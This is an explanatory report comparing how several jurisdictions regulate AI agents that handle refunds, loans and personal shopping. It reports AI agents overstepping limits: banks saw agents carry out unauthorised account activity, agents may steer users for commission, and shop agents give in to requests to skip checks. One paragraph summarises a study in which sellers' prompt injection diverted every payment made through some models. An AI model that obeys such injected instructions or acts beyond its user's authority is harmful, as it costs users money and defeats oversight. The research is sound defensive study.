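Much of this resembles the CMA's advice but is more detailed and has more legal force. The CMA asks for strong audit logs in one example without specifying how long to keep them, whereas the AI Act sets a minimum period. Banks can meet some of the monitoring and record-keeping duties through the internal controls that financial law already requires. Lenders must also assess how a credit-scoring system will affect people's fundamental rights before using it, and a rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision.

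### Telling customers under Article 50

Article 50 applies to both the refund agent and the loan agent. A provider must design any AI system that deals directly with people so that they learn they are interacting with AI by the start of the first interaction. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. It took effect on 2 August 2026.

The legal duty to build in the disclosure falls on the agent's provider. If a shop subscribes to a finished agent, the supplier is the provider. If the shop has a contractor build an agent on a bought-in model and launches it under the shop's own name, the shop is the provider. In both cases, a shop that removes the disclosure risks breaching ordinary consumer law by misleading customers.

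Under the CMA's test, a UK firm has to judge for each use of AI whether to disclose it, while the EU rule requires disclosure unless the use of AI is obvious. One sentence at the start of the chat satisfies both, so a retailer seems to have little reason to write different versions for the UK and Ireland.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The duties on systems listed in Annex III were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027, and delayed the duties on AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Articles 14 and 26 therefore don't bind the lender yet, but the disclosure rule in Article 50 does.

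A lender that launches its agent before the high-risk duties start in December 2027 may avoid them for longer. The AI Act applies to private firms' existing high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. Swapping the model for a much stronger one looks like a significant change, but correcting a sentence in the instructions doesn't. Courts and regulators will have to settle how often a firm can refine an agent before the small changes add up to a significant one.

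The delay matters less for loans, because other EU law already applies. The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. If a lender assesses an applicant using automated processing of personal data, the applicant can demand human intervention. A person must then explain the assessment, let the applicant respond, and review the decision on request. Europe's data protection rules on automated decisions give a similar right.

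Since 19 June 2026, EU law has required businesses that sell online to provide a withdrawal function, in effect a button for cancelling within the 14-day period. A retailer with customers in Dublin therefore can't make its refund agent the only way to cancel. This protects customers better than most forms of oversight would, because they can cancel without dealing with an agent that might talk them out of a valid claim.

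The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law, may add further requirements. The European Commission consulted on it between July and October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The consultation covered manipulative website design, personalised selling, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and chatbots that keep customers from reaching a person. The Act creates no duties yet, because the European Parliament and the member states must first agree on a text. Firms normally then get time to prepare, so a retailer planning for 2027 can treat the Act only as a sign of where EU rules are heading.

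### The FTC's general power in the US

The US has no federal law on AI agents that deal with consumers. It relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use it against most businesses, including the retailer and a lender that isn't a bank, but not against banks, which have their own regulators.

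A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the business meant to mislead anyone. An agent would meet this test if it told customers that the returns period had ended when the shop's terms allowed another month. Air Canada's chatbot met a similar test under Canadian law.

The test for unfairness is stricter. A practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to many people can count as substantial. If the retailer's agent wrongly refused ten $100 refunds a day, its customers would lose $365,000 in a year. Customers who believed the agent could hardly avoid the loss. The benefits the retailer might cite, such as faster answers and lower prices,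 don't depend on refusing valid claims.

Section 5 does not list any tests, logs or human checks, so a US retailer has to start from the harm it must avoid and work out which measures would prevent it. A UK retailer has to do the same under consumer law, but the CMA's four steps give it more direct guidance than the US retailer has.

Federal rules are firmer for loans. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its regulations, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them. Citing the lender's internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough under the regulations.

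An agent makes this duty harder to meet, because a reason it gives, such as "insufficient length of employment", may have played no part in its decision. A lender that passes such reasons to applicants could break the law even if the refusal was sound. A lender would be safer letting a conventional scoring model decide and using the agent only to collect documents and explain the result, because the lender could then trace which factors lowered the score.

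### California and Colorado

State laws add more specific duties, and California has several. Since July 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying or selling something. Clearly disclosing the bot removes the risk. The law probably doesn't cover an agent that only processes a refund, but it may cover one that poses as a human stylist and persuades the customer to take a more expensive coat instead. California's newer law on companion chatbots excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service.

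California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover significant ones, including those about lending, housing, jobs and healthcare, but not an £80 refund. From 1 January 2027, firms that already use software for significant decisions must notify people beforehand, explain on request how it works, and generally let them opt out. A firm doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision. The rules apply to larger businesses, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $27 million.

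The regulations apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. To stay outside them, a firm needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. This standard is close to the ICO's idea of meaningful involvement, and staff who approve everything they see would fail both. The state's privacy law also exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy statute. That includes much of what a lender knows about its applicants, so the new right may cover fewer loan decisions than its wording suggests.

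California's 15-minute rule for people stuck with a chatbot starts on the same day and may do more for a customer in Los Angeles who wants a refund.

State rules can be unstable. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, which would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The state postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version starts on 1 January 2027 and drops those two duties. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including those on loans, but it does not cover the refund agent. Firms must tell people that they use such a system, explain an unfavourable result, and give them a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

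A lender that prepared for Colorado's 2024 law would have written impact assessments that the state no longer requires. It would also have built a process for explanations and appeals, which it now needs in Colorado, California and the EU. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so firms have to follow the state laws unless a court blocks or Congress overrides them.

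### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has the most detailed advice on agents but the least law specific to them. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before launch, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

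For human accountability, the framework recommends checkpoints where the agent must stop and ask for approval: high-stakes decisions, actions that are hard to reverse, unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work, and limits that the user sets, such as a maximum purchase. Approval requests should be short and clear enough to judge. The framework warns about automation bias and tired reviewers, and advises organisations to train the people who approve actions and to audit whether their oversight works. The advice to audit goes further than the CMA's guidance and addresses some of the evidence that reviewers miss most planted errors.

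The checkpoints address a company's worries about what its agent might do more than a customer's worries about what it might refuse to do. The framework gives payments as an example of an irreversible action, so a retailer that followed the example literally would have staff approve £80 refunds but let the agent refuse them alone, which is the wrong way round for consumers. But the framework also tells organisations to fit the controls to the risk, so the retailer can have staff check refusals instead and still follow the advice.

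Singapore's guidance on testing is also more specific than the CMA's. It recommends checking whether the agent completes its task, follows policy, uses its tools correctly, and handles errors and unusual inputs. Organisations should test whole workflows as well as single steps, and repeat the tests because an agent's behaviour varies. They should then release the agent gradually, starting with fewer users or fewer tools, log what it does, and set alerts that lead to a defined response. For a serious anomaly, that may mean halting the agent until a person has looked at it. Customers should be able to find out what the agent can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong.

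Binding law still applies in Singapore. The Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act bans misleading claims and gives buyers of faulty goods a right to repair or replacement, with a presumption in their favour for the first six months. Lenders also answer to the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which in November 2025 proposed AI risk management guidelines that cover agents. Breaching such guidelines is not an offence, but the authority can consider a breach when supervising a firm.

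### The two agents under each regime

| Rules | Force and date | Refund agent | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK consumer law and CMA guidance | Law, with guidance since March 2026 | Respect refund rights; the CMA advises testing, monitoring and human review | Don't mislead applicants |
| UK financial rules | Law since 2023, with examples since October 2026 | Not covered at an ordinary shop | Check affordability, monitor outcomes, repair harm; a senior manager is accountable |
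| EU AI Act | Law; disclosure since August 2026, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Tell customers it is AI | The same, then human oversight, monitoring, six months of logs and explanations |
| EU consumer and credit law | National laws, with new duties since June and November 2026 | Offer a separate way to cancel online | Human explanation and review on request |
| US federal law | Law, long in force | Don't deceive customers or injure them unfairly | The same, plus specific reasons for a refusal |
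| California | Law; bot rule since 2019, other duties from January 2027 | Don't pose as a person to make a sale; connect customers to staff | Notice, and an opt-out or human appeal, unless the data is exempt |
| Colorado | Law from January 2027 | Not covered | Notice, explanation, correction and human review |
| Singapore | Consumer law, with voluntary framework since January 2026 | Respect rights over faulty goods; the framework advises checkpoints, testing and monitoring | The same, with stricter checkpoints and financial guidelines |

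Under all of these regimes, the business is responsible for what it tells customers through an agent, and a supplier's mistake is not a complete defence. The requirements are also stricter in all of them when the stakes are higher. A rejected borrower has a legal right to reasons or a human review in the EU and much of the US, and UK data protection law gives a right to human intervention where software alone makes the decision. But a customer wrongly refused a refund mostly has to rely on the ordinary rules about misleading statements and faulty goods.

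The requirements differ most on how a firm prepares and checks its agent. For a refund agent, regulators almost everywhere recommend testing, monitoring and human review but don't require them. For a loan agent, the UK already requires firms to monitor outcomes, and the EU will require oversight and logs from December 2027. US rules focus more on the reasons given to the applicant. Singapore describes good testing more fully than the others but doesn't require it.

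A firm that operates in all four places could reasonably adopt the strictest version of each duty that costs little to meet. Telling customers that they are dealing with AI, keeping logs for at least six months and offering an appeal to a human would meet a good part of the requirements in the table. Once the firm has built these measures for the EU, extending them to Singapore or the UK costs little extra.

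Refund decisions need separate test cases for each country. A customer who changes their mind on day 10, after wearing the coat to a party, can cancel in Manchester and Dublin, though the shop may deduct for lost value. Los Angeles and Singapore give no general legal right to return an online purchase for a change of mind, so the answer depends on the shop's terms, which cover only unworn clothes. If the lining tears on day 90 because of bad sewing, the customer can ask for a repair or replacement in Manchester, Dublin and Singapore, but in Los Angeles the outcome depends on state warranty law and the shop's own promises. An agent that passed all its tests in the UK could therefore give the wrong answer abroad, even if the retailer had complied with every rule on AI.

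## What changes when the agent works for the customer?

The customer in Manchester whose coat lining tore on day 90 may soon have a personal AI agent ask for the repair. The shop's refund agent would then deal with another piece of software.

A customer who buys through their own agent has the same rights against the shop as before, because the buyer is still a consumer. But the agent creates new problems. The customer has given it some authority to act, perhaps including the use of a bank card, and may not remember how much. The company that supplies the agent may earn money from the products the agent picks. And the shop or bank has to work out whether the customer authorised what the agent is trying to do.

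### The CMA's shopping and finance agent

In its March research paper, the CMA imagines an agent that manages someone's shopping, subscriptions and everyday finances. It tracks spending, watches prices, flags unused subscriptions, negotiates offers and looks for cheaper energy, insurance and broadband. It can buy things or switch supplier within limits the user sets. The CMA expects such agents to save people time and money, and thinks they could particularly help households that lack the time or confidence to compare deals.

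Suppose the user pays £40 a month for broadband and the agent switches them to a £32 deal, saving £96 a year. The user will probably be pleased. But if the agent could search only five of 30 broadband suppliers, and one of the others charges £26, the user is paying £72 a year more than necessary. They lose the same £72 if the agent found the £26 deal but chose the £32 one because that supplier pays the agent's provider a commission. And if the new connection is too slow for someone who works from home, the switch was a mistake regardless of the price.

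The risks the CMA lists include undisclosed limits on what the agent can search, switches that don't match the user's preferences, and hidden incentives. It suggests training the agent to disclose its limitations, incentives and affiliations. For example, an agent recommending a broadband deal could usefully tell the user that it compared five of about 30 suppliers and that the recommended one pays a £40 commission. A user who read only in the terms that the service "may receive commission" would learn neither of these facts.

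The CMA also wants it to be clear who is liable if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. When the instructions are vague, it is hard to tell whether the agent has done so. A user who asks for "something cheaper" hasn't said whether a 24-month contract is acceptable, so an agent that signs one has arguably followed instructions. The supplier can avoid many such disputes by having the agent ask about contract length once and enforcing the answer in the software around the model.

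### Whose interests the agent serves

The CMA warns that a personal agent may not be a "faithful servant". An agent designed to increase sales could steer its user, and the more it knows about them, the harder the steering would be to notice. Users may also find it difficult to leave an agent they no longer trust if it has learned their preferences over years and they can't move its memory to a rival.

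Human agents such as lawyers and estate agents owe duties to their clients. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, about a report by its senior fellow Sally Hubbard, presents policymakers with a choice between requiring AI agents to put their users first and allowing them to serve the companies that deploy them. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief, argues that companies that develop or deploy agents for consumers should have a duty of loyalty, particularly in finance and healthcare. In the US, the draft AI AGENT Act, as summarised by Senator Warner's office (2026), would require an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary must put the other person's interests ahead of its own.

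In the UK, leaving out information that a consumer needs for a decision can already be unlawful. Stanford HAI also argues that no current rule requires companies to disclose these conflicts of interest, which is too strong for the UK. The CMA says an agent is likely to break the law if it steers people in ways that harm their economic interests.

A duty of loyalty would still add to rules against misleading consumers. If the broadband agent clearly discloses its £40 commission and then recommends the £32 deal over the £26 one, it may have misled nobody, but it has not put its user first. However, it can be hard to decide what is in the user's interest, since a more expensive supplier may answer the phone faster. A strict duty could also end free services funded by commission, such as UK price comparison sites, which save many people money.

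In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers owed them no fiduciary duty, because the dealers were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One of the three customers still won on a separate ground, that a large undisclosed commission had helped make the loan relationship unfair. A company that promotes its AI agent as working only for the user would find it harder to argue that it was just another seller.

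### How shopping agents choose

Experiments suggest that even an agent with no hidden incentive can choose badly. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop where agents running on several leading models chose between competing products. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels to measure the effect of each.

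All the models favoured products in the top row, but they favoured different columns. They tended to avoid products labelled sponsored and to pick those the platform endorsed. Lower prices and better ratings helped a product, as they do with human shoppers, but how much they helped varied widely between models. So two people with the same preferences could end up with different coats because they use different agents. The researchers also had an AI system make small changes to product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, and some of those products gained a substantial share of sales.

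A supplier can test its own agent for this kind of bias by shuffling the offers. If an unbiased agent chooses between eight offers in random order, it should pick the first one about 100 times in 800 trials, with a standard deviation of about nine. If it picks the first one 130 times, chance is an unlikely explanation. To test whether commission affects the choice, the supplier can change which seller pays it, keep everything else fixed, and count how often the agent's choice changes. Outsiders would struggle to run this second test because they rarely know who pays whom.

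In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers studied markets where AI agents act for both customers and businesses. Customers' agents looked for restaurant meals or home improvement work, and businesses' agents replied with offers. The first experiments used 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The best models got customers close to the best possible result, but only when the search tool found the right businesses. Results got much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

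The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. The tricks ranged from fake credentials to prompt injection, in which a seller hides instructions to the agent in its message. None of them worked on Claude Sonnet 4. When the agent ran on GPT-4o or either of two smaller open models, prompt injection diverted every payment to the manipulative business.

A third experiment, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), had AI buyers and sellers negotiate prices with each other. Different models got noticeably different deals for the people they represented, and some AI buyers overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. If models that negotiate better cost more, the households that the CMA hopes to help could get worse deals.

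All three experiments tested older models in simulated markets, so the effects may be much larger or smaller with current models. None of the experiments gave the agent's supplier a financial stake in the choice. They therefore show how well agents shop, but not how often commercial agents favour whoever pays their supplier.

### From the first bank bans to the launch of Muse

In April 2026, months before the products arrived, the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, warned that agents were making liability, consent and user control less clear, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Firms had told the forum that they wanted regulators to coordinate and to base rules on outcomes and on how autonomous an agent is.

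US banks had to respond first because some of their customers were already using Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reported on 22 October that banks had seen agents carry out unauthorised activities and were rewriting their terms of service to ban them.

On 30 October the four UK regulators published their joint statement through the DRCF. They described the work each was already doing on personal AI agents, how they would keep cooperating as more people used the agents, and how existing law applies.

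They followed it on 16 November with a letter (DRCF, 2026) to the Chancellor, the Minister for AI and the secretaries of state responsible for digital policy and business, setting out what they expect from firms that bring these agents to market. The regulators wrote that some firms had contacted them early, but that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes that passage and welcomes the letter, but criticises the government for not publishing a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. A mistake in a benefits claim can do far more damage than buying the wrong coat, and Loosemore argues that rules designed for shopping shouldn't decide how agents deal with the state.

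Four days later, Collins (2026) reported in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* that big US banks were telling customers to stop giving agents their financial details, and that customers would have to deal with the consequences themselves if an agent was hacked or made a mistake.

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November. The CMA published its statement on the launch that day, and the FCA published its page on agents in financial services.

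### What the CMA asks of Muse

The CMA expects Meta and suppliers of similar agents to describe accurately how their agents work. When people sign up, the supplier should make them aware of the agent's risks and limitations. While they use it, they need the right information at the right moment, including what could happen if they give the agent more access to their data or more freedom to act.

Users must also be able to control the agent easily and understand what each choice changes. A single switch marked "let Muse handle my shopping" would probably fall short, because it combines several permissions. Someone might let an agent read their order history and put a coat in the basket, but not pay for it. Separate settings for reading order history, filling the basket and paying would make the choice clear, and the supplier could show an example of what the agent may do under each one.

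The agent's terms and conditions have to match the advertising and the way the agent behaves, and they shouldn't contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. If a company advertises an agent that takes care of everything, a clause making the user responsible for whatever the agent does would be such a surprise. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term doesn't bind consumers, even if they ticked a box to accept it.

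Meta had told the CMA of its launch plans several weeks earlier. After discussions about customers' statutory rights, Meta changed its terms to make them fairer. The CMA has not said which terms changed, so other suppliers can't use them as a model. The CMA has not approved Muse. It is still talking to Meta, says it will look closely at how the product works in practice, and has opened a form for reporting problems with any AI agent.

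The CMA also advises users, in guidance partly written with the ICO, to check what the agent can do without asking and whether each permission is for one task or ongoing, to consider starting in the most limited mode, and to review their settings regularly. This is sensible, but many people never open a settings menu, so the supplier's default level of autonomy will affect more users than the advice does.

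### When an agent needs FCA authorisation

A company may well need permission from the FCA if its agent arranges a loan to pay for a coat, but not if the agent only compares coats. In the UK, a company that carries on a regulated financial activity without authorisation or an exemption commits a criminal offence.

*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises the FCA's page, which lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. Reading a customer's bank data for them can also be a regulated service. The FCA's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, rather than only giving information. The FCA won't accept that a company is outside the rules because it calls itself a technology provider.

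| What the agent does for its user | Is authorisation likely to be an issue? |
|---|---|
| Compares coats and puts one in the basket | No |
| Reads bank transactions to find unused subscriptions | Yes, as an account information service |
| Instructs the bank to pay a bill | Yes, as a payment service |
| Introduces the user to a lender | Yes, as credit broking |
| Explains how pensions work in general | Usually not |
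| Recommends a particular investment to this user | Yes, as financial advice |

The last two rows are hard to separate for an agent. If a user asks how pensions work, an agent that remembers their salary, age and debts may tailor a general explanation so closely that it amounts to a recommendation. Albu reports that the FCA admits such questions are complex when a language model relies on personal context. The FCA expects clear disclaimers about the limits of financial information from AI, backed by safeguards.

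An agent's regulatory status can also change after launch, for example if an update lets a shopping agent apply for credit. The CMA's hypothetical agent switches insurance as well as broadband. Arranging insurance is a regulated activity, so the agent's supplier would probably need authorisation from the start.

Authorisation also helps a firm get access, because UK payment rules generally require banks to let authorised firms read accounts or start payments with the customer's consent, unless the bank has evidence of a risk of fraud or unauthorised access. A UK bank therefore has less freedom than the US banks to block every agent. It has a much stronger case for blocking an agent that logs in with the customer's password, because the bank then can't tell the customer from the software.

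### What consent to a payment means

Under UK law, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. Consent is simple to establish when someone types in their card details for a particular coat, but less so when they gave an agent an instruction a week earlier and the agent chose the coat, the shop and when to buy.

| What the user agreed to | What the agent did | Did the user consent to the payment? |
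|---|---|---|
| This navy coat for £80 | Bought it for £80 | Yes |
| A warm navy coat for up to £100 | Bought a thin navy coat for £95 | Probably, though the agent chose badly |
| A warm navy coat for up to £100 | Bought one for £140 | Probably not |
| "Sort out my winter clothes" | Bought three coats for £240 | Unclear |

In all four cases, the bank sees a valid instruction from the customer's card or account, so it can't tell the £140 mistake from a purchase the customer wanted unless it also receives the limit. Some payment systems already include such limits. In the UK, variable recurring payments let a customer authorise a company once to start payments within set limits, such as £100 at a time and £300 a month. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, users digitally sign either the exact basket or, for purchases made while they are away, an instruction with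 conditions such as a maximum price.

These records would settle the £140 case quickly, but they would do little to resolve the dispute over the thin coat, because the agent stayed within the signed limit but misjudged what "warm" meant. They also don't help if the user didn't understand the permission when signing it.

According to Albu, the FCA wants financial firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what consents it has, what it may do, and how a customer will get support if something goes wrong. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments from an agent, or from a digital wallet the agent controls, and what liabilities this would create. It hasn't told firms to accept or refuse such payments. It plans a "policy sprint" with firms, technology providers and policymakers.

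Shopping law has a similar gap. Under the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, an online shop must make sure the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, usually by pressing a button with a label such as "pay now". If the shop doesn't, the order doesn't bind the consumer. An agent can press the button, but it isn't clear whether the consumer has then acknowledged the obligation. In *AI shopping agents*, the law firm CMS calls the answers to how UK consumer law applies to these agents "uncertain and untested".

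### When a shop's customer is software

The retailer faces the same doubts about consent when a customer's personal agent contacts its refund agent. If the retailer offers an £80 voucher for a cancelled order and the customer's agent accepts, the retailer may not have the express agreement it needs to give a voucher instead of refunding the card. It is safer for the retailer to refund the card by default, or to message the customer and wait for their own reply.

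The shop could also ask a personal agent for proof that it represents the customer, such as a code sent to the phone number on the order. The shop should be careful about refusing all agents. It can have good reasons to stop software from buying up limited stock, but a customer with faulty goods has a legal right to a remedy, whoever asks for it on their behalf.

Personal agents will probably complain far more often than people do. If agents automatically appealed for all 200 customers the retailer refuses each day, staff would need more than 33 hours a day to handle the appeals, ten times as long as if one customer in ten appealed. This would be expensive, but the retailer would also hear from the ten customers a day it had wrongly refused, most of whom would otherwise have given up.

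The same persistence could help people without a valid claim, since shops' agents tend to give in to polite requests to skip the usual steps. A personal agent could try ten versions of such a request in a minute. This makes it more important for a program outside the shop's model to check the dates and amounts.

Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* considers a market in which customers and merchants both use agents, and customers' agents hide who they are acting for. Anonymity would make it harder for a shop to charge someone more because they are wealthy or in a hurry. It would also hide the signs of vulnerability that the CMA wants firms to act on, such as a remark about a bereavement, unless the agent passes them on.

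### Does the user's confirmation count as oversight?

When an agent asks "Switch to this £32 broadband deal and save £96 a year?", the user's answer is a form of prior approval. The user is often the best person to give it because they know things no employee of the supplier could, such as whether they want the blue coat or the black one, or whether they meant to cancel their gym membership or only pause it.

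But the user can't see the £26 deal that the agent left out. Everything in the question is true, so even a careful reader would agree. Asking for confirmation lets users stop actions they don't want, but it rarely helps them find a better option that the agent never showed them. It also works less well the more often the agent asks, because people tire of approving.

Only the supplier can see patterns across many users. Suppose an agent has 100,000 users who each confirm ten actions a month, and 1% of those million actions are wrong. If users catch 45% of the mistakes, as volunteers who saw only a short description did in Hossain and colleagues' study, 5,500 still go through each month. A bad contract looks like an isolated case to the user who gets it, but the supplier could see from its logs that thousands of people had signed up for 24 months after asking for something flexible.

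A supplier that relied only on the user's click would omit most of the safeguards in the CMA's case study, such as monitoring and a complaints process.

Relying on the consumer's approval would also move work and risk onto them. They have to read each request, know what a reasonable deal looks like and notice what is missing, without the training or records that a firm's own reviewers should have. If something goes wrong, the agent's supplier, the shop and the bank can all say that the consumer agreed, whoever the law eventually makes pay for the mistake.

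A fairer confirmation would tell the user what they can't easily find out themselves: how many suppliers the agent compared, who pays commission, how long the contract lasts and how to end it. It would also appear less often. The 14-day right to cancel should still apply when an agent places the order, so a user can reverse most ordinary online purchases. The right doesn't cover flights, hotel rooms for fixed dates or goods made to order. If the agent's supplier wants users to read the confirmation carefully, it could require one for a £400 hotel room but not for £12 socks.

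## What happens when a firm falls short, and is existing law enough?

A retailer whose AI agent wrongly refuses refunds can face a CMA investigation, claims from customers, or both. The CMA can act only against practices that harm consumers collectively. A single wrongful refusal is therefore a matter between the customer and the retailer, but ten a day for a month could lead to a CMA case.

### How a CMA case runs

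Until April 2025 the CMA had to ask a court to rule that a business had broken consumer law. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 it can decide this itself, order the business to repay customers and impose a fine. *Judge, Jury and Executioner*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes three decisions, each needing stronger evidence than the last. The CMA needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it opens a case, and reasonable grounds to believe there has been one before it issues a provisional infringement notice. It must be satisfied that there has been a breach before it issues a final notice.

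Suppose complaints about torn linings lead the CMA to open a case against the clothes retailer. The CMA would typically send the retailer a letter that describes the conduct under investigation and proposes a timetable. It would typically also name the retailer on a public case page, so bad publicity can start long before the CMA makes any finding.

The CMA can then demand information, which for an agent might include its instructions, test results and audit logs. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a business that supplies false or misleading information risks a fine of up to £30,000 or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and one that ignores a demand risks daily penalties. A retailer with no usable log could therefore risk a fine if it guessed how many customers its agent turned away and presented the guess as fact.

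After a provisional notice, the retailer typically has four to six weeks to reply and can ask for an oral hearing. It can try to end the case by offering undertakings, which are binding promises about its future conduct, or by settling, which means admitting the breach in return for a lower fine. Otherwise the CMA makes a final decision, which the retailer can challenge in court.

According to RPC, the maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a small firm can be fined more than 10% of its turnover. A shop with sales of £1 million a year could in theory be fined 30% of them. For a retailer with sales of £150 million, the maximum is £15 million. If its AI agent wrongly kept £80 from ten customers a day for 30 days, the total withheld would be £24,000, and a fine near the maximum would be hard to justify. Fines go to the Treasury, and customers get money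 back only if the CMA also orders redress or the firm agrees to pay it.

### The record to October 2026

*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), the CMA's own account of its first 18 months with these powers, reports 20 investigations. Between April and mid-October 2026, the CMA opened six of them and settled seven cases. In the same period it imposed over £11.8 million in fines and ordered over £2.3 million in redress, a ratio of about five to one. Most of the cases concern hidden charges or misleading reviews.

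None of the cases Cochrane describes concerns an AI agent dealing with customers. The closest is an investigation the CMA opened in July 2026 into how Microsoft told consumers about changes to their Microsoft 365 subscriptions, including the addition of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The investigation is not about anything Copilot did once people had it, and opening it was not a finding that Microsoft broke the law.

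The absence of cases is weak evidence that agents treat customers well. The CMA published its guidance only in March 2026, and people who believe an agent's refusal don't complain about it. The CMA might also treat an agent that added unwanted delivery insurance as an ordinary pricing case. Cochrane says the CMA is actively monitoring how firms market and use AI products and is working with consumer groups. Some of these groups, including Which?, can send the CMA a "super-complaint" about a whole market, which it must answer within 90 days. A super-complaint could reveal a fault that no single customer would recognise.

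### Chatbot cases in other countries

Few courts or regulators elsewhere have ruled on a chatbot's dealings with a customer, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is still the best-known finding against a company. By contrast, an internet court in Hangzhou, China, held in a ruling reported in January 2026 that a company was not bound by its chatbot's promise. The chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was mistaken. The company offered a general-purpose chatbot and had sold the user nothing, whereas Air Canada's chatbot was explaining the airline's own fares. The Hangzhou ruling would therefore be a poor defence for a shop whose agent misstates its returns policy.

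In 2025, Italy's data protection authority also found against the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, and fined it €5 million. The breaches concerned personal data and age checks, so the decision is little guide to how regulators would treat refunds.

Settlements are more common, but they don't test whether the regulator's view of the law is right. The most useful one for deployers is the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, although it concerned facial recognition rather than a chatbot. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used the technology to spot suspected shoplifters without testing its accuracy, tracking false matches or training staff properly. It said staff had followed and accused innocent customers. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The alleged failures are very similar to those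 the CMA's advice on training, monitoring and human oversight aims to prevent, and buying the system from another company did not protect Rite Aid.

In early 2025 the FTC settled a case against DoNotPay, which sold consumers a service it called a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that it did without evidence. In a later case, the alleged victims were businesses that might deploy AI agents. The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025 over software that the company said could replace human customer-service staff, alleging that it had misled small-business buyers about their likely earnings and their right to a refund.

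The Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated the Chinese AI company DeepSeek over weak warnings that its chatbot could invent facts. After DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, the authority closed the case without finding a breach.

The FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI companies is still open. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands don't establish that either company did anything wrong. The inquiry examines companies that build models, while most of the CMA's advice concerns businesses that use them.

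### What the customer can recover from the shop

Suppose the retailer bought its refund agent from a software company, which runs it on a third company's model. The third company updates the model, and the agent starts to classify badly sewn linings as ordinary wear and tear. It refuses a repair to the customer whose lining tore on day 90, and goes on refusing ten valid repair claims a day for 30 days before anybody notices.

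Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, the shop owes the customer a repair or a replacement at its own expense. Because the fault appeared within six months of delivery, the law presumes that the coat was faulty from the start unless the shop proves otherwise. If the shop doesn't repair or replace the coat within a reasonable time, she can return it for a refund or keep it for a lower price. If she paid a tailor £25 after the shop refused to help, she may be able to claim that too. She doesn't have to know that the shop used AI or that somebody updated a model.

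Her claim is based on the sale of the coat, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't affect it. A claim based only on the agent's false statement would be harder. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on liability for AI. According to the summary in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a court would probably treat a chatbot's words as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A clear disclaimer may weaken that inference. A&O Shearman therefore recommend disclaimers to deployers, but a shop can't use one to remove a buyer's statutory rights.

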